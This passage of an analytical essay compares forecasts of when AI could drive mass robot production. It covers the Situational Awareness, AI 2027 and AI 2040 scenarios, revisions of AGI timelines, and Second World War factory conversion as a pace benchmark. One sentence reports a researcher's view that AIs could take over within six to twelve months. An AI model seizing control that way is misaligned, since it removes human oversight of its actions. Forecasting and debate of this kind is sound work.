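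Simulation, the other method Aschenbrenner mentions, has also had successes. *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (Humanoids Daily, 2026) reports that Skild AI's robots played soccer in the real world after more than 140 years of simulated practice against themselves. But soccer depends mostly on running, balance and kicking, so this result is little evidence that simulation can teach fingertip control.

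The most relevant result for factories may come from a contest in Beijing in August 2026, described in People's Daily Online's *Getting a grip* (2026). The winning pair of robot hands picked up a screwdriver and fastened 18 screws in under five minutes, or about 17 seconds per screw. Fingered hands can evidently use tools now, but five minutes is too short to show whether they would last a year on an assembly line. Chinese companies sold about 19,200 such hands in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. Demand for whole humanoids still comes largely from places that need little dexterity. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in shipments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

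On this evidence, Aschenbrenner was right that robot software would improve quickly, but his claim about hardware was premature. He imagines robot technicians working at ten times human speed or more. An arm that follows the same path ten times as fast needs a hundred times the acceleration, and better software can't remove that demand on its motors and joints.

Brooks's dates are a weaker objection than his account of what is missing. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Both estimates are for human researchers, and Aschenbrenner argues that AIs will take over the research. But AIs would still have to build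 new hands and sensors and wait to see how they wore out. A hand that closes every five seconds, day and night, closes about six million times a year. Engineers can test many hands at once and run them harder than normal, which might cut the wait to months.

A robot factory may not need human-like hands. Brooks himself expects many specialized machines with wheels, simple grippers and varying numbers of arms, and he notes that soft shipping packages and suction grippers have evolved to suit each other. Superintelligent engineers could redesign other products in the same way. Brooks also warns that full-sized walking robots are dangerous to stand near, but this matters less in a factory without people. These points make a delay of a few years plausible despite the hardware problems, if manufacturers can get enough parts.

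### Regulation, resistance and the arms race

Aschenbrenner expects society to resist the rapid spread of robot factories and concedes that regulation could delay the explosion. But he argues that growth would take off wherever governments removed the barriers, and that competition might force them to do so for military production.

Aschenbrenner thinks a small lead in superintelligence could decide a war. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Superintelligent researchers might open a gap of that size within a year or a few years. Robot factories would then supply weapons in large numbers, perhaps thousands of interceptors for every missile an enemy could fire. A government that believed this would be reluctant to let a planning dispute delay a factory, and Aschenbrenner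 expects an industrial mobilization on a scale America hasn't seen for a long time.

Exempting the military could eventually produce the growth rates in Situational Awareness without any change to civilian rules. Suppose military production starts at 3% of the economy, roughly the American share today, and doubles every year while everything else grows at 3.5%. Total growth would pass 30% only in the fifth year, and by then military production would make up nearly a third of the economy. Voters and taxpayers would have to accept something close to a war economy in peacetime.

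Rivalry with China has also removed few barriers so far. Aschenbrenner himself complains that American power projects get stuck in environmental review, permitting and regulation for a decade. He would presumably reply that officials don't yet grasp what superintelligence means and will act differently once they do.

His plan for avoiding war could weaken the pressure he relies on. He hopes the United States will gain a clear lead, perhaps two years, and then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for limits on the technology. If China accepted, governments would have less reason to override local opposition to robot factories.

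## How later forecasts and scenarios moved the dates

In *AI 2027*, robot output reaches a million a month about a year after superintelligence. Aschenbrenner allows a few years for this. Both robot dates are the expected date of superintelligence plus a delay, so they move whenever forecasters revise their AI timelines, even if nothing has changed in robotics. Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised theirs several times since April 2025, first to later dates and then back towards earlier ones.

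Adding a year to a median date works only if the delay is certain to be a year. Suppose superintelligence has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, and the robot build-up that follows has the same odds. The median for each step is one year, but both steps take one year only 36% of the time, so the median for the two together is eleven years rather than two. Lifland described a milder case on AXRP: his median dates for automated coding and for AGI were three years apart, although his median for the time between them was only 15 months. A robot date that assumes a delay of exactly one year is therefore likely to be somewhat early.

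### Later dates in 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their AGI dates much earlier before they wrote AI 2027. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to a history compiled by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was still 2060 in 2021. The changes since 2025 are much smaller, but they still exceed the single year AI 2027 allows for the robot build-up.

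Some of the first delay came from errors that critics found. In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model behind AI 2027's starting date. The model relied partly on time horizons, a measure developed by the evaluation group METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes four and a half and the third about four, and the total for infinitely many doublings is

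5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

On that assumption, the time horizon becomes infinite in about four years, however short it starts. Titotal objected that there was little evidence for a curve of this shape, although the early dates depended heavily on it. A graph the team had circulated also didn't match a typical run of its own model.

The team conceded the point about the graph and withdrew one of its arguments for the accelerating curve. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points that led to changes in the model, and that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems earlier. But he rejected titotal's broader case against making this kind of forecast. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because of evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down.

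The critique went to the core of the model but led to a delay of only two years, partly because Lifland had never fully trusted the model. The model's forecast for an AI that could replace the best human programmers was December 2028, while his own median was 2030. Titotal's complaint about the shape of the curve has held up well. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that disagreement over the curve's shape "can lead to vastly different predictions" and added two other methods for that reason.

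The team released a new model on the last day of 2025. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before then. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Lifland's median for superintelligence was about 2036, so if robot production reached a million a month one year after superintelligence, it would do so in about 2037.

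Several newspapers reported the change as a retreat from 2027. The AI Futures Project complained that they had compared the old modal (single most likely) year with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by two to three years since AI 2027 came out. Lifland told AXRP that the modal year had moved much less, to 2028 or 2029 for both forecasters. An early 2026 update of the AI 2027 story would put production at a million robots a month in 2029 or 2030.

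### Earlier dates in 2026

The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates earlier instead. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off every human software engineer than stop using AI for software engineering. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

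The date moved earlier partly because time horizons were doubling faster than the team had assumed. Kokotajlo, impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | AGI plus one year (arithmetic) |
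|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2029 and 2032 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | End of 2030 and 2034 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | December 2031 and January 2036 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2030 and mid-2034 |

The last column gives the earliest robot dates that fit a one-year delay, because superintelligence comes after AGI. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's date for mass robot production moved two to three years later, and by April 2026 it had moved earlier again by about half that amount. Neither change came from his view of how long it takes to build robots.

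In August 2026 the team's dates moved slightly earlier again. The AI Futures Project now put most weight on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

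5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

which gives about May 2028. The answer depends heavily on the present level of uplift, and nobody knows that very well. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in a survey. Starting from 4 and doubling every three and a half months, which the team derived from such surveys, the automated coder arrives in about nine months, in the spring of 2027. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low. Starting from 1.1 and keeping Kokotajlo's five-month doubling, the wait is 38 months and the date is late 2029.

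Extrapolating from revenue and from time horizons gave much the same date as extrapolating from uplift, and Kokotajlo said this agreement made him a little more confident. The team also compared real events with AI 2027 and found that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

Less than three months later, the forecasters revised their dates again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. By this measure, events were five months ahead of AI 2027.

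All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather do without its human researchers than without its AIs. The forecasters give AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so their medians range from 2027 to 2028 or later.

Lifland and colleagues extended the recent trends in several ways. One method tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and puts the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Another extends the growth in researchers' reports of how much AI helps them, and gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, or somewhat later if the runs must also match the smaller speed-up of the previous May.

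These results agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Much of the input comes from inside one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The forecasters wrote the post in a hurry, warned that the modelling might contain errors and couldn't settle on why their August model had failed. Different methods had agreed in August too, so their agreement in November doesn't guarantee that the new forecast is right. Still, a measured acceleration is better evidence than most of the evidence behind the earlier revisions, and an early date for superintelligence deserves more weight than it did at the start of 2026.

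Other people also moved their dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

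If superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and the delay is still a year, robot output reaches a million a month at the end of 2028, as in AI 2027's race ending. If the five-month lead over the story lasts, superintelligence arrives in about July 2027 and robot output reaches that level in about July 2028. A forecaster whose median for superintelligence is 2028 or later would expect that output in 2029 or later. After 19 months of revisions, the schedule is again close to what Kokotajlo expects, but only because his AI dates have returned to where they were.

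Since August, the team has made these forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so any robot date calculated from them is conditional on that too. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened, the AI dates and the robot dates would no longer apply.

### Whether the delay would stay the same

A fixed one-year delay implies that the robot industry would be equally ready whenever superintelligence arrived. But faster progress in coding wouldn't give Tesla and other companies more time to build the fleets that AI 2027 relies on.

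Small changes in the AI date have little effect on how many robots are being built when superintelligence arrives. Suppose robot output doubles every year without superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives five months early, robot output at that point is about 25% lower, which is less than half a doubling. A large change matters much more. Between 2027 and Lifland's earlier median of 2036, yearly doubling would multiply robot output by 512. Ordinary companies might then reach a million robots a month before superintelligence existed, so the delay between superintelligence and that level of output would be zero or negative.

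Lifland's forecasts already allow for something like this. In January 2026 he forecast AGI a year and a half earlier than the team's model, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. In a slow transition, AI systems short of superintelligence would have years to improve chips, factories and robots, and some of those improvements would help produce better AI. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, who worked on the new model, made a similar adjustment. He thought a gap of more than five years between automated coding and AGI would be quite unlikely if the model included the automation of hardware research.

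The rule that robots arrive one year after superintelligence therefore works best when superintelligence is forecast to come early. A late forecast for superintelligence is little help in predicting when robots will arrive.

### AI 2040 and its limits on robots

In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and four co-authors published a second long scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. The plan, called Plan A, allows AI to improve until it roughly matches top human experts in about 2035, then holds it near that level for several years.

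Robots spread throughout the delay. Countries that join the agreement confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which inspectors monitor much as they monitor data centres. They also cap the growth of robot production at fourfold a year. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots. Demand is so far above the limit that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. One purpose of the cap is to stop countries from rapidly rebuilding their chip factories if the agreement collapses.

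A limit of fourfold growth a year is very loose by the standards of any existing industry, since it allows robot production to double every six months. That is faster than the one-year doubling time AI 2027 gives for its robot economy as a whole, though a single product can outgrow the wider economy for a while.

The figure of 80 million could refer to the robots produced in 2032 or to all those in existence. If it means annual production, the United States makes 6.7 million robots a month. If it means the stock, and the stock has quadrupled from 20 million in a year, the country adds five million a month. AI 2027 puts production at a million a month at the end of 2028. If that rate doubled every year, it would reach five to 6.7 million during 2031. The cautious plan would then have robot numbers only about a year behind AI 2027's reckless scenario, though the comparison is rough because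 AI 2027's total may include China.

The permit price also indicates how much robots are worth in the scenario. Eighty million permits at $200,000 each come to $16 trillion, about half of current annual US output. A buyer would pay $200,000 for a permit only if the robot could earn back both that and its own purchase price before the permit expired.

American output in the scenario grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, doubling about every 14 months. In a footnote that a reader quotes under the launch post, the AI Futures Project has world GDP growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, and adds that it would grow more without the limits on AI and robots. A 200-fold rise over the decade averages 70% a year. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans have paid work.

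In AI 2040, tens of millions of robots are at work eight years before superintelligence arrives, directed by AIs that are no better than human experts. If that is realistic, the industrial explosion needs AGI and a great deal of automated labour but not superintelligence, which would affect how quickly the build-up goes.

The growth figures deserve less trust than the argument about order, because they come from an economic model and AI 2040 describes its plan as "plausible enough to aim for". The cap would also be hard to enforce. Governments sharing out 80 million permits could argue for years about what counts as one robot, and manufacturers would have a strong incentive to make each machine that needed a permit do as much work as possible.

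### Slower robots in Android Dreams

Robots spread much more slowly in *Android Dreams*, a scenario about the robotics industry, than in AI 2027. Its leading American company, the fictional Waytek, has just over 100,000 robots by 2030. The factories in AI 2027 would make that many in three days at the end of 2028.

The difference comes from how the robots learn. Waytek buys cheap Chinese hardware and picks a simple job, such as sorting packages. People operate the robots by remote control to record examples of the work, and the company trains its AI on the recordings until the robots reach 80% of human performance. Then it offers their labour to the owner of a sorting facility. The scenario calls the years from 2026 to 2030 the "Vertical Era", because companies automate one narrow line of work at a time. Sceptics in the story complain that the robots can't generalize or reason.

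Under these conditions a company can't grow simply by building more robots. It also has to collect data for each new job and fit the machines into each customer's operations. People do most of that work, and it is slow. The robot factories in AI 2027 avoid this delay because their robots can already do most physical jobs when mass production begins.

The two scenarios conflict less than their numbers make them seem. *Android Dreams* describes an industry in which human engineers and operators still teach the robots. A superintelligence might greatly shorten both teaching and integration, because it could learn from less data and handle the integration itself. But it would have to start with the factories and robots that existed when it arrived. If the whole industry were making 5,000 robots a month at that point, reaching a million a month would take a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings.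 To do that in a year, output would have to double about every seven weeks. If the industry were already making 100,000 a month, output would have to double only every three and a half months.

The size of the robot industry when superintelligence arrives therefore deserves almost as much attention as the arrival date. It is also easier to track. Erdil gave Patel a prediction that people can soon check. He expects that by 2027 AIs will be able to control robots that fold laundry, or do similarly simple physical tasks, at roughly human speed. That would be a real advance on the robots in *Android Dreams*, but still far from running a factory. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is later than any of the robot dates in AI 2027, Situational Awareness or AI 2040.

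In the comparison below, an asterisk marks a robot date calculated by adding a delay to the forecast date for superintelligence. The delay is three years for Situational Awareness and one year for the others.

| Scenario or forecast | Published | Superintelligence | Mass robot production | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | June 2024 | 2028 or 2029 | 2031 or 2032* | 30% a year or more, for the economy |
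| AI 2027, race ending | April 2025 | December 2027 | A million a month by the end of 2028 | Robot economy doubles in about a year |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | April 2025 | April 2028 | A million a month projected for mid-2028 | Robot economy doubles in about a year |
| AI 2040, if there is no agreement | July 2026 | 2030 | 2031* | – |
| AI 2040, Plan A | July 2026 | 2040 | US cap of 80 million robots in 2032 | Just over 80% a year, for US output from 2033 |
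| Kokotajlo's latest forecast | November 2026 | 2027 | 2028* | – |
| Android Dreams | – | – | Over 100,000 robots at the leading US company by 2030 | – |

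## Wartime factory conversion as the model for the build-up

AI 2027 bases the pace of its robot build-up on the American mobilization for the Second World War. In the AI Futures Project's account, car factories switched to making planes and tanks, raw materials went to weapons instead of consumer goods, and transport networks changed to match. In the scenario, the conversion happens about five times faster, and the build-up continues until the robot economy is as large as the human one and has to find its own raw materials and energy.

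Aschenbrenner also writes about mobilizing "America's industrial might", though mostly to build data centres, power plants and chip factories. He quotes the physicist Niels Bohr, who told a colleague in 1944 that building the atomic bomb had meant turning the whole country into a factory. His historical comparisons are about spending and borrowing. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of GDP in their peak years. During the Second World War the United States borrowed over 60% of its GDP, equivalent to more than $17 trillion today. Britain and Japan each borrowed over 100% of theirs. He expects companies to invest $1 trillion a year in AI by 2027, which would be about 3% of American GDP.

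These precedents make it believable that a frightened government could pay for robot factories, but they don't show how quickly anyone could build them. In the 1940s, most of the delays after the government agreed to pay had causes other than money.

### Converting the car industry

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. American companies could make at most 15,000, and they still built each one largely by hand. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes how disputes over contract terms held up orders that summer. Congress cut the permitted profit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8% of cost, and the manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for only 33. In October Congress replaced the profit limit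 with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off new plants over five years.

The car companies were harder to persuade. They were enjoying their best sales since 1929, and none would convert its factories while its competitors went on selling cars. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, head of the United Automobile Workers, proposed using the industry's idle capacity to make 500 fighters a day. The companies replied that they could convert only 10–15% of their machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal parts. By June 1942 they had converted 66%. This gives some reason to be cautious about claims that today's car plants couldn't make robots, especially if the evidence comes from carmakers.

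In the meantime the government paid for new plants in which Buick, Studebaker and others could make aircraft engines. It eventually provided 89% of the $3.84 billion that went into American aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. But in 1941 the car industry's output of aircraft engines and parts was worth less than 5% of its output of cars and trucks. Large-scale conversion began only after the attack on Pearl Harbor that December, when the government banned the production of passenger cars and light trucks from the end of January 1942.

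The Army Air Forces in World War II gives average times for getting a plant into full production.

| Task | Average time to full production |
|---|---|
| Build a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 months (18 to the first acceptable plane) |
| Switch an aircraft plant to a different type of plane | 28 months |
| Build a new aircraft engine plant | 23 months |
| Convert a car engine plant to aircraft engines | About 23 months |
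| Enlarge a working aircraft plant | About 21 months |

In wartime, converting a car engine plant to make aircraft engines took about as long as building a new plant, because the special machinery took as long to make as the building took to put up. This is a problem for AI 2027, which relies on conversion for its early start. Other kinds of conversion usually saved time, however, and carmakers have since become faster at converting plants. Epoch AI estimates that a full refit of an American car assembly plant now takes six to ten months.

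The car companies also made fewer aircraft than is usually assumed. Only Ford and a division of General Motors assembled planes on a large scale, and together they produced under 9% of the total weight of airframes (planes without their engines) between 1940 and 1944. But carmakers working under licence supplied more than half of all engine horsepower. Aircraft engines were fairly similar to car engines, but the Air Corps had concluded in 1940 that most car factories lacked the space and clearances to assemble aircraft. Robots would fit easily in car factories, so in this respect they are more like the engines than the whole planes.

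### Shortages and growth

As the industry overcame one shortage, it ran into another. Machine tools were scarce until the end of 1942, according to *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the same history. A bomber plant in Omaha had half its tools by January 1942, when it should have been fully equipped. Aluminium was the next problem. In March 1942 a War Department official reported that Ford could double its daily output of one large engine if it could get the metal. The aluminium shortage eased in the second half of 1943, after the government began allocating steel, copper and aluminium centrally.

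The aircraft workforce grew from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. Assembly lines made this possible because a new worker had to learn only one small part of the job. But so many workers left that in 1942 manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people to gain 1,000. Managers were even scarcer. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to over 100,000 each five years later. In March 1943 the chairman of the Aircraft Production Board blamed delays mainly on bad management, while the Army Air Forces blamed a lack of materials. The cause of the delays matters for AI 2027 because a superintelligence could supply good managers almost at once, but not aluminium.

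The pressure to deliver finished planes also led the manufacturers and the military to neglect spare parts. By the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes to supply parts for the others. A government that judged its robot programme by the number of robots made each month could easily repeat the mistake.

American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. Output grew by 222% in 1941, 146% in 1942, 80% in 1943 and 12% in 1944, when the military began to cut its orders. Production by weight grew faster, rising 45-fold and doubling about every nine months, because the average plane became much larger.

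The speed of the build-up depends partly on when one starts counting. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-plane factories authorized since June 1940 had delivered a plane. Older plants, enlarged during the previous two years, sustained production through 1942. British and French orders had paid for much of the early expansion and, by the official history's estimate, brought forward the peak of American production by as much as a year. The United States seems to have mobilized very quickly after Pearl Harbor because it had started well before. AI 2027 expects Tesla and others to have built robot fleets and factories by 2027, which would be the equivalent of this early expansion. If those fleets and factories turn out to be small, the comparison should start in 1940.

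### Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, was the best-known aircraft factory of the war. It was a new plant on a new site, built with government money, though it is often cited as the great example of what carmakers could do. Weber (2001), in *A Historical Perspective*, dates the government's request for 1,200 B-24 heavy bombers to December 1940. Another company, Consolidated Aircraft, had designed the B-24. Construction began in April 1941 on what would become the largest assembly plant in the world.

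Ford intended to make bombers the way it made cars. A Ford car had 15,000 parts, while a B-24 had nearly half a million, according to the blog Towns and Nature (2020). More than 300,000 rivets in over 500 sizes held each plane together. Ford's engineers produced five miles of blueprints a day for four months, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*. Meanwhile, the Army issued eight sets of design changes between September 1940 and December 1941.

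The plant was making parts by September 1941. SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* dates the start of bomber production to 15 May 1942, about 13 months after construction began. That was five months faster than the average for a new assembly plant. Reaching full output took almost two more years.

*Willow Run Bomber Plant*, published by The Henry Ford, the museum that Ford founded, attributes much of the delay to the design changes. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, so every change required slow, expensive alterations to the assembly line. Labour was the other difficulty. The plant stood in the countryside with little housing nearby, and for a time workers quit about as fast as Ford could hire them. Critics called the plant "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and February 1943 and was not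 impressed by Ford's explanations.

In April 1944 the plant finally met its target of a bomber an hour. Its employees worked two nine-hour shifts, six days a week, and finished 453 planes in 468 working hours. *Willow Run Bomber Plant* puts the peak workforce at more than 42,000. In 1944 the plant produced 92.6 million pounds of airframes, more than half as much as all of Germany. Ford was planning to raise output to 650 planes a month when the government cut its order because the war against Japan needed a newer bomber.

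Willow Run took 36 months to go from groundbreaking to peak output. At five times the speed, it would have taken a little over seven months. That would fit within the year that AI 2027 usually allows for the build-up, but not within the about four months allowed in the slowdown ending.

### What other demand shocks did to growth

A single factory or war could be unrepresentative, but Epoch AI compared growth before and after six demand shocks. Each multiplier in the table is one year's output divided by the previous year's, so 1.25 means 25% annual growth. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

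| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration | Doubling time of yearly output after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 5½ months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5½ months |
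| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

The acceleration is the multiplier after the shock divided by the multiplier before it. Epoch AI's range for the most comparable cases runs from 1.4 for Soviet tanks to 2.2 for American fighters. This range excludes rubber, which grew from almost nothing, and first-person-view drones (small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera).

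To apply this to robots, Epoch AI multiplies their present growth by the same factors. If output now doubles every d months and a shock accelerates it by a factor a, then

present yearly multiplier: m = 2^(12/d)

new doubling time in months: 12 × ln 2 / ln(a × m)

The output of four-legged robots doubles every 10 months, so m, the factor by which it grows each year, is about 2.3. An acceleration of 1.4 raises m to 3.2 and shortens the doubling time to about seven months, while an acceleration of 2.2 raises m to 5.1 and shortens the doubling time to about five months. Epoch AI's published range is five to eight months. For robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones, which are growing more slowly, the formula gives doubling times of eight to 20 months, a somewhat wider range than Epoch AI's 10 to 16.

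The doubling time for American fighter production fell from 37 months to eight, so by that measure growth became more than four times faster, a bigger change than the acceleration of 2.2 suggests. However, the 2.8-fold annual growth in fighter production probably owes a lot to the first years of the build-up, when output was small. The official figures in *The Production Record* show fighter production growing 2.4-fold in 1942, 2.2-fold in 1943 and 1.6-fold in 1944.

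### From 100,000 to a million a month at wartime speed

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, robot output has to grow from 100,000 a month to a million. American tank production grew 4.47-fold a year, faster than anything else in the table except rubber. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes

ln 10 / ln 4.47 = 2.303 / 1.497 ≈ 1.54 years

or about 18 months. At the rate for American fighters it takes 27 months, for Soviet tanks 43 months and for recent artillery shells 52 months. The scenario projects the whole increase in about four months. That is between four and five times faster than the tanks and almost seven times faster than the fighters, so the AI Futures Project's fivefold speed-up is roughly enough only if it applies to one of the best wartime cases.

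This calculation starts with factories that already make 100,000 robots a month. If converting them took 23 months, as it did for a wartime engine plant, conversion and the growth to a million robots a month would together take about 41 months. A conversion that began in January 2028 would reach that rate in mid-2031, which fits the few years of delay that Aschenbrenner allows. The two steps would partly overlap, because some factories would be expanding while others were still being fitted out, so 41 months is probably too long.

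Compressing 41 months into one year requires a speed-up of a little over three. Alexander and Kokotajlo assumed nearly the same speed-up when they said that superintelligent managers would need a third of the time. Compressing the work into four months would require a speed-up of about ten. The wartime record therefore fits the slower version of the forecast much better than the projection for mid-2028.

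Epoch AI started from a different scenario, in which robots suddenly become far more useful at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of wartime acceleration would raise that to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Humanoid output alone would pass a million a month between the spring of 2030 and early 2031. These figures assume human managers throughout. Epoch AI's figures are lower once it accounts for factories and parts.

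### How well the comparison fits robots

The war is good evidence that a rich country can redirect most of its heavy industry and keep output growing quickly for several years. It also shows how much factories improve with practice. At Consolidated's San Diego plant, the labour needed to build a B-24 fell from 24,800 hours in January 1943 to 14,500 a year later. As Epoch AI points out, the demand for robots that can do most manual work might be larger than the demand for any weapon, so companies would have even stronger reasons to solve each shortage.

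But the factories of the 1940s mostly made things that somebody had already designed. Consolidated had started work on the B-24 in September 1938, more than two years before the government approached Ford. Five combat planes that companies began to design after 1938 took an average of three years to get from the first drawings to the 500th plane. The P-51 fighter took two years and the B-29 bomber four. Superintelligent designers could save much of this time, but not all of it. The P-47 fighter first flew in May 1941 and the Army accepted the 500th in December 1942, so even an instant design would have left 19 months of testing, tooling and early production.

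Rapid invention can also interfere with mass production. By May 2028, the AIs in AI 2027 have made decades of design progress and are presumably still making more. The wartime air forces had a milder version of this problem because combat kept revealing needed changes. They let the factories build a standard model, then altered the finished planes at 28 modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Robots have an advantage because companies can improve their software without changing the assembly line. A better hand or a lighter leg would still require new tools, and OpenBrain would have to decide each time whether the improvement was worth interrupting production.

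The government's power over supply was just as important. For most of 1940 and 1941 it relied on persuasion and profit, and the carmakers kept making cars. Their buying power also let them compete successfully with arms makers for metals, equipment and services. This changed when the government ordered them to stop making cars and then took central control of metals. AI 2027 instead begins with a voluntary sale of factories. The carmakers of 1940 saw little profit in aircraft, so a voluntary sale is plausible if robots are far more profitable than cars. But waiving red tape inside a special economic zone doesn't give anyone priority for motors and steel made outside it. To secure that priority, the government would need wartime powers or OpenBrain would have to outbid everyone else.

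Synthetic rubber production grew faster than anything else in Epoch AI's table, but it still took four years to become an industry, even with massive government funding and an urgent military need. Very fast growth from almost nothing can take years to produce a useful amount. If robots need a new kind of hand or joint that nobody yet makes in large numbers, its production may also take years to scale up, even if car plants convert as quickly as they did in 1942.

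Artillery shell production for Ukraine is the closest case to a build-up without total war. American and European governments badly wanted more shells, which are simple, familiar products, yet output grew only 1.7-fold a year. Robot output might not grow much faster if governments considered robots important, but not important enough to halt car production.

Epoch AI's figures for drones are harder to interpret. It has production rising by only 32% a year after the shock, but it also reports that makers of first-person-view drones went from craft workshops to more than two million a year, at first without any conventional factories. The two claims are compatible only if the growth figure covers a larger market that already existed. If so, the table understates how quickly people can expand production of a simple machine made from parts already on sale. Small drones and basic wheeled robots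 might follow that example, and AI 2027 counts drones towards its million robots a month, but a humanoid that can take over a factory job has far more specialized parts.

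## How much faster superintelligent managers could build

AI 2027 estimates its dates by dividing wartime production times by a speed-up multiplier of about five, meaning that a job goes about five times faster under superintelligent direction than under human direction. At the pace of American tank production, a tenfold increase takes 18 months. The multiplier cuts this to a little under four months, which agrees with the figure of about four months in the slowdown ending.

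The agreement depends on choosing tanks, because output of the other weapons grew more slowly. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to convert the plants. With conversion time included, the 41 months estimated earlier become about eight. OpenBrain starts converting factories in February 2028, so it would reach a million robots a month in October. That is a few months later than in the slowdown ending and a few months earlier than in the race ending.

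A five-fold speed-up would fit five years of growth into one, so annual output would grow by much more than a factor of five. Tank production grew 4.47-fold a year. Five such years of growth would multiply output by 4.47 five times, or nearly 1,800-fold, in a single year if nothing ran short.

The AI Futures Project shows no calculation for the number, but it says the AIs would instruct workers through their phones, stay in contact with every supplier and track each part on its way to the factory. The project attributes this work to "almost a million superintelligences", but when the conversion begins in its scenario, in February 2028, OpenBrain has 400,000 copies of an AI that isn't yet superintelligent. Each copy thinks at 75 times human speed. Together they are still equivalent to 30 million managers, so a shortage of supervision is unlikely to be the problem.

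### The Colossus data centre

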